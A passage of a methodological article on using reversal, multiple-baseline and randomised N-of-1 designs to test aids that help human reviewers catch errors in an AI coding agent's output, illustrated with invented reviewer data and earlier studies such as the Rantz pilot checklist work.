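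Stopping at A-B may still be justified. In *Using Single-Case Designs in Practical Settings*, Lanovaz, Turgeon and colleagues (2019) examined 501 A-B-A-B graphs from theses and dissertations to see whether the first A-B comparison would have led to the right conclusion. In about 85% of cases, the later phases replicated the initial effect at least once. They suggest that a large enough first effect might make replication unnecessary, though they call the idea "rather controversial" and want more research before practice changes.

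The figure is reassuring about the treatments in those theses, but it may be too optimistic for new ones, since students whose treatment did nothing in the first B phase had little reason to carry on and produce an A-B-A-B graph. An oversight study also has more rival explanations than usual when the software changes every few weeks.

When the aid is removed, the mean falls back to 12.2. In the smoking example, cigarettes stay expensive after the programme stops, so if people return to their old habits, the price can't be what made them cut down. Similarly, a permanent update to the agent on day 7 might explain the reviewer's rise but not the fall on day 13.

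A temporary event could explain both the rise and the fall in the score. For example, an experienced colleague might have sat beside the reviewer from day 7 to day 12. An A-B-A study can't rule this out, which is a good reason to add the aid again. Kratochwill and colleagues don't accept A-B-A or B-A-B designs as sufficient, because each contains only two changes of condition.

When the aid returned on day 19, the mean number of errors caught rose again, to 16.8. For the helpful colleague to explain this, the colleague would also have had to return that day. All three changes went in the predicted direction, and each appeared within a day. The reviewer never caught more than 14 errors without the aid or fewer than 14 with it.

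The mean in each condition was about 0.7 higher the second time. That may be due to practice or luck, but it is small compared with the differences of four to five errors between adjacent phases. The record therefore supports the claim that, over these 24 days, requiring a written reason, together with the time it took, raised the number of errors this reviewer caught from about 12 in 20 to between 16 and 17. A statistical test can estimate how often chance would produce a pattern this clear.

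### When the score does not come back down

The table below shows other ways the second baseline (days 13 to 18) could have gone, with the other three phases unchanged. The last column is a measure the What Works Clearinghouse uses to check whether an effect has reversed. Each day of the first baseline is paired with each day of the second, and the measure is the proportion of pairs in which the later day is better, with ties counted as half. Two similar baselines score about 0.5. The score is 1 if every day of the second baseline is better than every day of the first.

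| Second baseline | Errors caught, days 13–18 | Mean | Overlap measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11, 14, 13, 10, 14, 11 | 12.2 | 0.61 |
| Slow return | 16, 15, 15, 13, 12, 12 | 13.8 | 0.82 |
| Failed reversal | 16, 17, 15, 18, 16, 17 | 16.5 | 1.00 |

The Clearinghouse's limit is 0.85, which it describes as "relatively arbitrary" and deliberately lenient. The slow return passes, although the reviewer took three days to get close to the old level. In the failed reversal, neither removing nor restoring the aid changes anything, because 16.5 and 16.8 are practically the same. Only the first of the three predictions has come true, and the evidence is no better than an A-B study would give.

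One possible explanation is that the reviewer learned something lasting. Writing 180 reasons a day may have taught them where this agent tends to go wrong, and they may still have known this on day 13. Pilots in one experiment similarly kept their gains after feedback stopped. The HHS Office of Population Affairs' *Using Single-Case Designs to Build Evidence* (2023) advises against reversal designs for outcomes that tend to last once acquired, such as knowledge and self-efficacy (a person's confidence that they can do something).

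Researchers don't always follow that advice. *Assessing the Effectiveness of STAPP@Work, a Self-Management Mobile App* describes an A-B-A-B study of an app for work stress. The study is a useful precedent for adding and removing a digital aid at work, but one of its outcomes was confidence in coping, which may well persist after the app is removed.

Alternatively, something else may have raised the score on day 7 and persisted. Perhaps the agent began explaining its changes more clearly, or the reviewer moved to a part of the code they knew well. The timing slightly favours an outside cause over learning, since the score jumped at once and skill usually builds up over days. However, a person can learn a good checking routine in a morning.

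Or the reviewer may still be using the aid. After the text box is removed, they might keep a notes file or silently ask themselves why each change is sound. *Supporting the Conversational Behavior of Adolescents with Autism Spectrum Disorders* used an A-B-A-B design partly because its researchers thought participants could easily stop monitoring their own conversation. But it is harder to be sure that someone has stopped monitoring themselves than to take away a checklist or a video.

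The score can't separate these readings, so the researcher needs other records:

- Release notes and work logs may reveal an outside cause. If other reviewers who never had the aid also improved on day 7, that would be strong evidence for one.
- Review times can point to informal use. If the reviewer still spends the extra hour after the text box has gone, they are probably still doing some of the work it required.
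- A longer second baseline may show the score drifting down as a habit fades, while a permanent outside cause would keep it up.

Silent self-questioning is arguably both learning and informal use, and the distinction may not matter to an employer. If six days of writing reasons improve a reviewer's checking even after the form is removed, the form could be a short training exercise instead of a permanent rule. But a researcher can't conclude this from a failed reversal alone, because an outside cause would produce the same scores. Kratochwill and colleagues recommend a multiple-baseline design when an intervention is likely to change people permanently.

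### Withdrawing the AI instead of the aid

The same four phases could test the effect of the AI itself, with A as work without the agent and B as work with it. Unlike withdrawing a written reason, this addresses the exposure question, but the experiment is much harder to run.

The main difficulty is that removing the AI changes the task. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied interfaces designed to manipulate their users, and had each participant do eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing an AI agent. This is a sensible way to test whether oversight makes people more or less likely to fall for the manipulation. But a person working alone has no agent to correct, so scores from the solo tasks can't measure control. The code reviewer would have the same problem, because without the agent they would be writing code and would have no AI errors to catch.

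One way round this is to keep the test constant while the rest of the job changes. In every phase, the reviewer could spend an hour a day checking archived changes from the agent, some with planted errors, and do the day's other work with or without AI. But the reviewer is then never wholly free of AI, and the daily hour of checking may preserve the skill that the researcher expects to decline.

Some operators will refuse to give up the aid, as some developers did when METR asked them to work without AI. For those who agree, the effect may not reverse before the second baseline ends. Suppose a reviewer catches 14 errors in the daily test before using the agent, 11 after two months with it, and still 11 after two weeks without it. The agent may have eroded a skill that takes months to rebuild, or something unrelated may have permanently lowered the score. Researchers can't distinguish these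 explanations with a short second baseline, and they couldn't conclude from the unchanged score that the agent was harmless.

Some employers may start withdrawing AI for their own reasons. Mitchell and colleagues propose that employers give people regular practice without AI and also rotate them between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. This rotation could supply the phases of a reversal design, provided the researcher chooses the dates rather than a manager reacting to a bad week. But rotation is meant to prevent skill loss, so a study built on it might find little loss because the rotation works.

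### Taking away something that seems to protect people

By day 12 of the invented study, the researcher has some evidence that the written reason helps, but plans to remove it the next morning. The planted errors never reach anyone, but the agent makes errors of its own. Suppose it makes five a day and the reviewer catches them at the same rate as the planted ones. Over the six days of the second baseline, about 12 real errors would get through, compared with about 6 if the aid had stayed.

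The argument for going ahead with the withdrawal is that the evidence on day 12 is still only an A-B comparison. An employer who acted on it might make every reviewer spend an hour a day on a form that does nothing, and might drop some other check because the form seemed to cover it. The withdrawal also returns the reviewer to the conditions of two weeks earlier, which everyone accepted then. This argument is persuasive if six extra bugs would just annoy six users, but not if the code runs an infusion pump, because the researcher now has a reason for concern that nobody had at the start.

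When errors could hurt someone, a second person can check everything the reviewer approves before release. The extra check should run in all four phases. If it ran only when the aid was off, the reviewer might be less careful on those days, which would make the aid look better than it is.

A shorter withdrawal also reduces the risk. On the first three days of the original second baseline, the reviewer caught 11, 14 and 13 errors, already a clear drop from the previous phase. Stopping there would have halved the number of extra errors that got through. The What Works Clearinghouse gives its top rating to reversal studies with at least six data points in the first baseline and five in each later phase, but three per phase can still earn the middle rating. Kratochwill and colleagues would accept one or two data points for extreme self-injury, a precedent for relaxing the rule when waiting is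 dangerous.

However, a short withdrawal works only if the aid's effect stops quickly. In the slow return above, the values for the first three days were 16, 15 and 15, and a researcher who restored the aid then would have recorded a failed reversal.

Ending on B, with the aid restored, answers the objection that the study leaves the operator without something useful. *Single-Case Experimental Designs to Evaluate Novel Technology-Based Health Interventions* recommends this ending for that reason and because it adds a replication. Ending on B does not address the separate problem of errors missed during the second baseline, while the aid is removed.

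Researchers sometimes have a reason to end on A, the phase without the aid. *Effects of a Standing Program for Ambulatory Children with Myelomeningocele*, a study of children with a form of spina bifida, used A-B-A-B-A partly to learn whether the benefits would last. Each participant received a summary of their own results, which they could take to a doctor if they wanted to buy the standing device. An operator whose study ends without the aid should get at least a summary of their own results and the option of having the aid back.

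If the operator already uses the aid when the study begins, the researcher can run B-A-B-A-B. The operator has the aid at the start and end, and the condition changes four times, but the researcher has to remove the aid twice and can't measure how the operator performed before first using it. If even three days without the aid would be too dangerous, the researcher needs a design that doesn't require removing it.

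## Multiple-baseline designs: starting at different times

Nobody can withdraw a training course, so testing one with a reversal design would probably end in a failed reversal. *Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research* gives the similar example of a pacemaker, which no doctor would remove to complete an experiment.

A multiple-baseline design repeats the comparison across several people. Each operator receives the aid on a different planned date, and researchers check whether each operator's score changes soon after that date and not before. Researchers use this design more than any other single-case design. Slocum, Pinkelman and colleagues (2022), in *Threats to Internal Validity in Multiple-Baseline Design Variations*, cite a review in which 54% of studies used a multiple-baseline design alone and another 25% used mixed or combined designs.

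### A schedule for four reviewers

In an invented example, a company wants to know whether a half-day course on an AI agent's typical faults helps its code reviewers. Four reviewers, Ana, Ben, Cara and Dan, all start on Monday 1 February and do one session each working day, with 20 planted errors per session. Before the study begins, the researcher fixes four baseline lengths (6, 9, 12 and 15 sessions) and draws names to decide who gets which. Each reviewer takes the course on the afternoon of their last baseline session, and the study ends after session 21.

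| Reviewer, in the order drawn | Baseline sessions | Calendar days in baseline | Date of course | Days since previous course | Sessions after course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 6 | 8 | Mon 8 Feb | – | 15 |
| Ana | 9 | 11 | Thu 11 Feb | 3 | 12 |
| Dan | 12 | 16 | Tue 16 Feb | 5 | 9 |
| Ben | 15 | 19 | Fri 19 Feb | 3 | 6 |

The draw matters because a manager would otherwise be tempted to send whoever had just had a bad week, which invites regression to the mean. Clinical researchers already use such draws. *Adapted Behavioural Activation for Bipolar Depression* describes a plan to randomly assign 12 participants to baselines of three to eight weeks. The drawback is that a fixed date can arrive while a reviewer's score is still climbing, and the researcher must then accept a poor baseline or abandon the draw.

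Having four reviewers also leaves one to spare if somebody changes jobs. *The Effects of In-Phase Bilateral Upper-Limb Exercises on Corticospinal Plasticity*, a trial in people with multiple sclerosis, enrolled five patients for the same reason, although its criteria required only three.

If the course works, the averages might look like this. Bold figures come from sessions after the course.

| Errors caught, out of 20 | Sessions 1–6 | 7–9 | 10–12 | 13–15 | 16–21 |
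|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 11.7 | **16.0** | **16.3** | **15.7** | **16.5** |
| Ana | 13.2 | 12.7 | **17.0** | **17.3** | **16.8** |
| Dan | 10.3 | 10.7 | 10.0 | **15.0** | **15.3** |
| Ben | 12.0 | 12.3 | 11.7 | 12.3 | **16.7** |

Suppose the course has no effect, but on the morning of Tuesday 9 February the vendor releases a version of the agent that explains its changes more clearly, which makes errors easier to spot.

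| Errors caught, out of 20 | Sessions 1–6 | 7–9 | 10–12 | 13–15 | 16–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 11.7 | **16.0** | **16.3** | **15.7** | **16.5** |
| Ana | 13.2 | 16.7 | **17.0** | **17.3** | **16.8** |
| Dan | 10.3 | 14.7 | 15.3 | **15.0** | **15.3** |
| Ben | 12.0 | 16.3 | 16.0 | 16.7 | **16.7** |

Cara's row is identical in both tables, so we need the other three rows to tell whether the course or the update caused her improvement. When the course works, the improvement appears later in each successive row, and Ben is still catching about 12 errors ten days after Cara has improved. When the update is responsible, everyone improves in the same column. Nobody's score changes again after the course, so there is no sign that the course helped, although an easier task also leaves less room for it to help.

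No reviewer loses the aid in this design, but some have to wait for it. Suppose, as in the reversal example, that the agent makes five real errors a day and reviewers catch them at the same rate as planted ones. The staggered schedule would then let through about 20 more real errors than sending everyone on the course on 8 February. Those errors count against the design if the company could have trained everyone at once, but if the trainer can take only one person at a time, some reviewers would have to wait anyway.

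### Pilots who kept their gains

The nearest precedent comes from flight simulators. *The Effects of Feedback on the Accuracy of Completing Flight Checklists* (Rantz, 2007) tested eight student pilots with instrument ratings on a computer-based trainer. Feedback on their checklist use began at different times for different pairs. At baseline, the pilots' averages ranged from 21 to 39 items correct out of 40. With feedback and praise, all eight came close to a perfect score, and they stayed there after the feedback stopped.

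A later paper, *Using Graphic Feedback to Eliminate Checklist Segment Timing Errors* (Rantz, 2010), summarises what appears to be the same experiment, with averages of 53% at baseline, 98% with feedback and 99% afterwards. The 53% is hard to reconcile with the earlier range, because if one pilot averaged 39 items and nobody averaged fewer than 21, the mean of the eight would be at least 58%. The flights may have been scored or averaged differently in the two accounts, but the improvement is large in both.

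Rantz's 2010 paper also describes an experiment in which six pilots flew a simulated Cirrus SR20, alternating between paper and digital checklists of 70 items. Each two-hour session contained four flights. After each baseline flight, the experimenter reviewed the pilot's flight path but didn't mention the checklist. Once a pilot's baseline looked stable, the experimenter also showed the pilot two graphs after every flight. One plotted the number of items done correctly on each flight, and the other showed how many items the pilot had done correctly, done incorrectly or left out at each stage of the latest flight. The experimenter praised any improvement but never said which items were wrong. The graphs stopped once the pilot had scored at least 95% on three flights in a row with either type of checklist, and the pilot returned 60 to 90 days later for four more flights.

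In *A feedback intervention to increase digital and paper checklist performance* (2011), Rantz and Ron Van Houten reported that pilots' checklist accuracy rose from 38% on paper and 39% on the digital version to nearly 100% on both, and stayed there after the feedback graphs stopped. The dissertation version, Rantz's *Comparing the Accuracy of Performing Digital and Paper Checklists* (2009), reports averages of about 90% during feedback and 99% or more afterwards, so the pilots were still improving when feedback ended. It also reports a slight drop at the 60-to-90-day follow-up.

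Rantz suggests that the vagueness of the feedback may explain why its effect lasted. A pilot might remember completing all six items of the descent checklist and then see a graph that marked all six as wrong. The only explanation would be that the pilot had started the checklist at the wrong moment, and a pilot who works that out is likely to remember it. This is a conjecture, and Rantz asks for more research on how pilots form such rules.

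With only one pilot, a lasting outside cause could have explained the failed reversal. Staggering the feedback made this much less likely, because an outside cause would have had to take effect separately at each start date. Practice would have had to take effect after a different number of flights each time, always just as the graphs appeared. The staggered starts therefore supported the causal claim, while the withdrawal tested whether the pilots still needed the feedback.

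An oversight study would probably produce less tidy results. The pilots had a written list of the correct actions and mostly needed to carry them out at the right time, but a reviewer has no list of the agent's mistakes. A reviewer who rejects one more code change may also be raising a false alarm, whereas completing one more checklist item at the right moment is never an error. And an AI agent can change during the study, while the Cirrus checklist was the same on every flight. Feedback could still help reviewers, but there is little reason to expect them to reach 99%.

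The recent study *Integration of virtual reality and eye-tracking-based feedback system improves rehabilitation observation skills* used staggered baselines to test training in what to look at. That skill is closer to searching for faults than following a checklist is, though it doesn't involve judging an AI system's output.

### Days, sessions and dates

The length of the stagger depends on which threats the researcher wants to rule out. Slocum and colleagues identify three, and each requires a different kind of gap between tiers.

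| Threat | Example in an oversight study | What must differ between reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Maturation: change that builds up over time, with or without a study | A reviewer gets to know the code, or gets bored with it | Number of days in baseline |
| Testing and session experience: change that builds up with each session | A reviewer learns what planted errors look like | Number of sessions in baseline |
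| Coincidental events: change that begins on a particular date | The vendor updates the agent | Calendar date on which the aid begins |

If Cara improved when she did because learning to recognise planted errors takes about six sessions, for example, then Ana, Dan and Ben would also have improved after about six sessions, before they took the course.

The February schedule separates the reviewers in all three ways because each does one session a day. If they did three a day, the baselines would still be 6, 9, 12 and 15 sessions long, but they would last only two, three, four and five days, and all four courses would take place within a single week. An unusually good or bad week could then affect everyone's results. Slocum and colleagues note that most published studies report only the number of sessions, so readers can't tell whether this has happened. They recommend that researchers state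 the days and sessions in each phase for every tier, along with the number of calendar days since the previous tier's change. The schedule above gives most of this information.

They do not set a minimum gap, because it depends on how quickly the aid works and how noisy the scores are. When a reviewer catches about 60% of 20 planted errors, the average of three sessions has a standard error of about 1.3 errors, so a gain of four errors would be visible but a gain of one would not. The schedule would also fail if the course took two weeks to show benefits, because Ana, Dan and Ben would all have taken it before Cara improved.

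The same problem affects the exposure question. An employer could introduce the AI system itself on staggered dates, but if control declines gradually over six weeks, start dates three days apart would produce four declines that look simultaneous. The start dates would have to be weeks apart, and people still waiting for the system would need a constant test, such as reviewing archived AI output, to provide a baseline.

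### Whether everyone has to take part at the same time

Ana, Ben, Cara and Dan go through the study at the same time, so the design is concurrent. Under the strict definition in Slocum and colleagues, everyone must finish each session before anyone starts the next. In a nonconcurrent design, people join when they become available. Cara might take part in February, Ana in April and Dan in July, each with a different planned baseline length. This would suit an employer who hires a reviewer every couple of months.

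Textbooks generally rate the nonconcurrent version lower. One textbook quoted by Slocum and colleagues calls it "inherently weaker", and another recommends it only when the standard version is not feasible. The usual reason is that a concurrent design lets the researcher compare tiers on the same date. If Cara improves on 9 February and the other three do not, their unchanged scores suggest that nothing else happened that day to make reviewing easier. If Ana doesn't start until April, she has no score for 9 February to compare with Cara's.

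Slocum and colleagues reply that the unchanged scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Cara may have been sleeping badly and recovered that week. An event in her private life would not show up in anyone else's record, however carefully the researcher synchronised the sessions. Other events reach everybody but affect only some people. In their example, all the residents of a group home get peanut butter sandwiches for lunch, and only those with a mild allergy behave differently afterwards. They think the stronger evidence is that the score changes in one tier after another, each time just after the aid arrives. A nonconcurrent design provides that evidence too, and when the starts are months apart, a single event is even less likely to explain more than one of the changes.

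The journal published five commentaries on the article. According to the reply by Slocum, Joslyn and colleagues (2022), *Revisiting an Analysis of Threats to Internal Validity in Multiple Baseline Designs*, four accepted that nonconcurrent designs can be rigorous. Two of those four still preferred concurrent designs: Horner and Machalicek (2022), in *Honoring Uncontrolled Events*, and Kratochwill, Levin and colleagues (2022), in *Examining and Enhancing the Methodological Quality of Nonconcurrent Multiple-Baseline Designs*. Kratochwill and colleagues suggest strengthening nonconcurrent designs with more replication and randomization. The fifth commentator, Kennedy, maintained that nonconcurrent designs can rule out some coincidental events but not many others.

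Horner and Machalicek describe a scenario in which three classrooms receive a social skills programme in October, November and January. Unknown to the researchers, the three teachers share one copy of an entertaining new social studies programme, which reaches each classroom on the day the social skills programme starts. All three classes improve because of the social studies programme rather than the social skills programme. Slocum and colleagues reply that this would require three perfectly timed coincidences, which would confound a concurrent or reversal design just as easily.

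They are right about the classrooms, but in a workplace the timing might not be a coincidence. A company that rolls out a new version of its agent one reviewer at a time may well schedule each person's training for the day they get it. Each reviewer would then improve when training starts, but because of the new version, and the researcher would not detect this by running the tiers concurrently. The researcher would have to keep the rollout separate from the training, and randomizing the training order helps only if the person planning the rollout doesn't follow the same order.

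The reply also argues that comparing tiers is either unreliable or unnecessary. If the gaps between start dates are too short to separate the effect of an outside event from that of the aid, the comparison can't be trusted, and if they are long enough, the repeated changes are sufficient on their own. This argument works well when every tier gives a clear result. But suppose three reviewers improve clearly and Dan improves only slightly, on a day when the agent may have changed. Ben's score for that day would be useful, and a nonconcurrent study might not have one.

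The concurrent version therefore seems the better choice for oversight studies when enough reviewers are available. The most likely outside event is an update to a system they all use, and comparing tiers can detect shared events. In a nonconcurrent study, a log of model versions could serve much the same purpose, provided the vendor announces every change. Dropout is also a greater risk in a long study, and Christ (2007), in *Experimental control and threats to internal validity*, warns that nonconcurrent designs may be more prone to it.

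If Dan is ill for two days during a concurrent study, his session 10 no longer falls on the same date as Ben's, so a graph plotted by session number will line up scores from different dates. Plotting scores by date avoids this.

Researchers still disagree about how much a nonconcurrent study proves. *Improving Use of Social Communicative Gestures by Children with Autism* (2026) describes its own study as nonconcurrent and concedes that readers may see it as just a series of A-B comparisons.

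### When colleagues share tips

Cara comes back from the course and tells Ana that the agent often fails to handle empty files. Ana starts checking for this the next day and tells Dan. By the end of the week all four reviewers have improved, although only Cara has taken the course. The course caused the improvement, because what Cara learned was useful enough to spread to the others. But the record looks much like the one produced by a model update, so a researcher following the usual logic would conclude that something other than the course was responsible.

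Slocum and colleagues trace the underlying problem to a 1975 paper by Kazdin and Kopel. A comparison across tiers depends on two assumptions that are hard to satisfy together. The aid must affect only the reviewers who have received it, because otherwise the untrained reviewers improve too early. Outside events must affect all the reviewers, because otherwise researchers can't detect those events in the untrained reviewers' scores. Reviewers who share an office are likely to be affected by the same events, but they are also likely to talk to each other, which could spread the effect of the aid to those who haven't received it.

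Where the two aims conflict, Slocum and colleagues would keep the tiers apart, because they put more weight on the repeated changes than on the comparison across tiers. Studies of AI oversight may partly avoid the conflict. Four reviewers in four cities who have never met can't easily share tips, but if they all use the same version of the same agent, an update will still reach them all on the same day. They will have fewer local events in common, such as a noisy office move, so the comparison will miss more of those.

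If the reviewers have to share an office, the researcher can ask them not to discuss the course until Ben has taken it, which is eleven days in this schedule. The researcher can also ask each reviewer, before their own course, what they have already heard about it. The timing of changes in the scores may help distinguish shared tips from an update, since tips tend to spread unevenly, while an update should affect everyone's next session. Some aids, such as a forced pause, barely spread at all, because Cara can't pass one on to Ana by describing it.

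### Staggering across operators, tasks or tools

Each reviewer in the February study contributes only one A-B comparison. The staircase is good evidence that the course helps reviewers like these, but weaker evidence that the course helped Ben in particular, because something in his own life might have changed on 19 February. An employer who wants to know about Ben can instead stagger the aid across his tasks or AI tools, so that all the tiers come from him.

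| Each tier is | Outside event likely to reach every tier | Outside event likely to reach one tier | How the aid might spread early |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator | An update to the AI system they share | Illness or family trouble | Colleagues share tips |
| A task done by one operator | Illness, or an update to the AI system | New rules for one kind of work | The operator uses the lesson on another task |
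| An AI tool used by one operator | Illness | An update from one vendor | The operator uses the lesson on another tool |

Suppose Ben checks code changes, test reports and security alerts. He could receive a guide to the agent's typical faults in code first, then one for reports, then one for alerts. If better sleep were the cause of his improvement, his scores on all three tasks should rise together. A study staggered across operators could not have shown that pattern. But general advice, such as "check what the agent left out", would probably improve all three tasks as soon as he received it for one. Staggering across tasks suits specific aids much better than general ones.

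Staggering across tools has the same weakness, although it may be less serious if the tools fail in different ways. An update to one vendor's tool should affect only one tier, so the other two won't reveal it, but it also can't explain improvements in all three. The researcher should check whether any of the tools share an underlying model, because one update to that model could change several of them at once.

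A researcher can also stagger start times in two directions, for example across participants and settings. Behaviorist Book Club's *The Compound Multiple-Baseline Design* describes a 2025 proposal by Lloveras and colleagues to do this so that researchers can avoid starting treatment while a baseline is still trending. Two reviewers who each use the same two AI tools would provide four tiers. Comparing one reviewer's results on both tools could then reveal the effect of that reviewer's illness, and comparing both reviewers' results on one tool could reveal the effect of an update to that tool.

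## Randomised N-of-1 trials: switching conditions by chance

In a randomised N-of-1 trial, the researcher changes the condition many times, compared with only three in a reversal design, and chooses the timing at random. This works for a forced pause, which the researcher can turn on or off every morning, but not for a training course, which an operator can take only once.

The researcher divides the study into periods, such as days, and tosses a coin to decide which periods include the aid. In the reversal study above, the code reviewer worked six days without the aid and then six with it, so one stressful week could fall almost entirely within a single phase. If the condition changes from day to day, that week includes days with and without the aid. Tossing a coin also prevents the researcher from introducing the aid, knowingly or not, at a time that would make it look more effective.

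Daza notes that some medical researchers use "N-of-1 trial" for two designs: Type 1, in which the condition is chosen at random for each period, and Type 2, in which the condition changes only between a few long phases. Type 1 trials are about as old as modern clinical trials. *Randomization Inference When N Equals One* (Liang and Recht, 2023) traces them to 1950, when doctors gave arthritis patients a randomly chosen treatment at each of several visits. Technology companies now run similar experiments, often called switchbacks. In one, an app's users got a randomly chosen version for 30 minutes at a time.

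### Eight pairs of days

In an invented example, Eva reviews 200 code changes a day from an AI agent, and the researcher plants errors in 20 of them. The aid is a ten-second wait before the approve button works, which adds about half an hour to her day.

The trial lasts four weeks. Each week, Monday and Tuesday form one pair of days, and Thursday and Friday form another. For each pair, the researcher tosses a coin to decide which day has the pause. On Wednesdays Eva works without the pause, and her score doesn't count.

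| Pair | Day with the pause | Errors caught with the pause | Errors caught without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday | 16 | 11 | +5 |
| 2 | Friday | 15 | 12 | +3 |
| 3 | Tuesday | 17 | 11 | +6 |
| 4 | Thursday | 13 | 14 | −1 |
| 5 | Tuesday | 16 | 12 | +4 |
| 6 | Friday | 15 | 13 | +2 |
| 7 | Monday | 18 | 11 | +7 |
| 8 | Friday | 15 | 12 | +3 |
| Mean | | 15.6 | 12.0 | +3.6 |

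Eva caught more errors with the pause in seven pairs out of eight, and 3.6 more on average. The fourth pair went the other way, which chance could explain even if the pause helped equally every day. If her true hit rate were 78% with the pause and 60% without it, at least one pair in eight would come out at −1 or worse about half the time.

As in a reversal design, the researcher has to check that false alarms didn't rise along with hits. Because eight coin tosses determined the schedule, the researcher can calculate a p-value from the 256 schedules they could have produced.

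### What the average means

On any one day, the effect of the pause is the number of errors Eva would catch with it minus the number she would catch without it. Nobody can observe both numbers, because Eva works each day only once. Daza calls this difference the period treatment effect, and its average over all the periods in the trial the average period treatment effect, or APTE. In slightly simplified notation, for *m* periods,

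APTE = (1/*m*) Σ E[*Y*ₜ(1) − *Y*ₜ(0)], summed over *t* = 1, 2, …, *m*

where *Y*ₜ(1) is the score in period *t* with the aid and *Y*ₜ(0) is the score in the same period without it. The E stands for an average over all the sequences of pause and no-pause days that chance could have produced before period *t*.

Eva's trial has 16 scored days, so *m* is 16. The researcher sees only one of the two scores for each day, but the two days in a pair are equally likely to get the pause, so an unusually easy Monday is as likely to make the pause look better as to make it look worse. If one day's condition doesn't affect the next day's score, the mean of the eight differences is an unbiased estimate of the APTE.

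This is an average over one person's days, so Daza avoids the usual term "average treatment effect", which refers to an average over people. The average applies to days like those in the trial. If the vendor releases an agent whose errors are harder to spot, 3.6 may no longer be a good estimate for Eva.

Daza also assumes that the relationship between the aid and the outcome stays the same throughout the trial. That is a strong assumption in a study of long-term oversight, because Eva may get used to the ten-second pause and start spending it looking out of the window. Her record shows no sign of this, as the average difference was 3.25 in the first four pairs and 4.0 in the last four. But a month may be too short for the habit to form, particularly when the pause is absent most days.

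Liang and Recht instead define the effect of a treatment as the difference between what would happen if the person always had it and what would happen if they never did. An employer thinking of making the pause permanent wants to know this effect. The two effects are equal if each day's pause affects only that day. If the pause becomes less effective with constant use, an alternating trial will make it look better than it would be if permanent, and a reversal design with long phases would be more informative.

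### Why the days come in pairs

Tossing a separate coin for each of the 16 days would be simpler, but about one time in five it would produce a split of 11 to 5 or worse. It could also put most of the pause days at the end of the month, when Eva might be better at the job anyway. Pairing the days gives both conditions the same number of days and compares each pause day with a nearby day. Statisticians call such groups of periods blocks.

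The order matters more when there are only a few periods. Suppose the researcher sets the condition each week for four weeks, the pause does nothing, and Eva catches one more error each week through practice. If A is a week without the pause and B is a week with it, the order AABB would suggest that the pause adds two errors caught per week, and ABAB would suggest that it adds one. ABBA would correctly show no effect. *Digital N-of-1 Trials and their Application in Experimental Physiology* (Konigorski, Ried-Larsen and Schmid, 2024) rates AABB as less useful because it mixes the effect of the treatment with the effect of time.

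Researchers sometimes have to rule out good schedules because participants wouldn't tolerate them. Konigorski and colleagues describe a trial that compared two diets in eight-week periods for children with inflammatory bowel disease. Parents doubted that their children could stick to the stricter diet for 16 weeks running, so the researchers allowed only ABAB and BABA. Another team excluded schedules that began with two control periods because it feared participants would drop out. As a result, more control periods fell late in the trial, which complicated the analysis. An oversight trial could also have to rule out some schedules if operators found the aid tiresome.

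Pairing also makes the schedule partly predictable. Once Eva knows Monday's condition, she knows Tuesday's, and if she dislikes the pause she might leave a long, tedious batch of changes for the day without it. The researcher can prevent this by setting each day's batch before tossing the coin. Blocks of four days, with the pause on two of them, would make the next day's condition harder to predict.

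### How long a period should last

N-of-1 trials work best when the treatment takes effect and wears off quickly. According to Liang and Recht, the standard analysis also assumes that the person's baseline is roughly constant, which is why doctors have mostly used these trials for chronic conditions and fast-acting medicines.

Shorter periods allow more switches. Forty working days can hold 20 pairs of days or four pairs of weeks. Eva would face the same 800 planted errors either way, but with weekly periods a single bad week would affect one of the four comparisons. Planting more errors in each week would not solve this. Konigorski and colleagues cite Lolli and colleagues' argument that repeated measurements within one period are no substitute for repeating the treatment.

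Periods can also be too short. An hour of Eva's work would contain only two or three planted errors. If the pause appeared on randomly chosen code changes, she might take it as a hint that those changes deserved attention and skim the rest, which would exaggerate the pause's apparent benefit.

The researcher also has to decide which part of each period to score. Liang and Recht imagine two treatments, each given for two days. One produces a benefit of 1 on the first day and 2 on the second, while the other produces nothing on the first day and 2 on the second. Scoring only the second day would make them look equal, although the first treatment averages 1.5 a day and the other 1. Scoring every day would reveal the difference, but the early scores could also include effects left over from the previous condition.

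Researchers call such a leftover effect carryover. Suppose the pause helps Eva catch four more errors that day, and the habit of slowing down helps her catch two more the next day. Pairs with the pause on the second day would show a difference of four, but pairs with it on the first day would show a difference of only two, because she would also catch two extra errors on the day without the pause. In Eva's record, the average difference was 3.7 when the pause came first and 3.6 when it came second. That's reassuring, but with only three pairs in one group and five in the other, the comparison could easily miss a carryover of one or two errors.

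Separate daily tosses would handle simple carryover better than pairs do, because the second day of a pair always follows the opposite condition. With daily tosses, pause days and other days would follow a pause day equally often, so a fixed bonus of two errors would raise both averages by the same amount. In Daza's model, carryover then changes the average effect only if yesterday's pause alters how much today's pause helps.

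The usual precaution is a washout, which is time for the effect to fade before the next scored period. Eva's unscored Wednesdays and weekends serve as washouts between pairs. Daza describes a more cautious trial, in which two researchers tested themselves to see whether lack of sleep raises blood glucose. Each of eight periods began with either a normal night or one of no more than four hours' sleep, followed by two nights of recovery. The trial therefore took 24 days to produce eight days of results per person, and only one researcher collected enough data to analyse.

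A washout without any treatment can harm patients, so doctors sometimes continue treatment and ignore the first results after each switch. Konigorski and colleagues call this an analytic washout. This method would suit Eva's trial if she needed time to adjust each morning, because the researcher could wait an hour before planting errors and still plant all 20.

### Eva knows when the pause is on

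Patients in a drug trial can take identical capsules without knowing which ones contain the drug, but Eva will almost certainly notice a ten-second wait. Randomising the days still makes the comparison fair, but Konigorski and colleagues point out that participants' awareness of the condition changes what the researcher is comparing. The treatment is now the pause together with Eva's knowledge of it. She may check more carefully on pause days because she believes the pause helps, or less carefully because she resents it.

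This may not matter much to an employer, whose reviewers would also know about a permanent pause. But if Eva tries harder because she wants the experiment to succeed, she may stop when it ends. A researcher who wants to explain why the pause works has a bigger problem, because the trial can't separate the effect of ten seconds of thought from the effect of a daily reminder that someone is counting.

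The scorer can still be blind to the condition, as in the other designs, and so can whoever plants the errors, if they do it before the coin toss. Full blinding is more realistic when the trial compares two versions of an AI agent. If both work through the same screen, the operator needn't know which one produced the day's output, though an experienced reviewer might recognise its style.

### The nearest real trials measured speed

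The closest real cases tested whether AI makes programmers faster. None of them measured whether the programmers caught the AI's errors.

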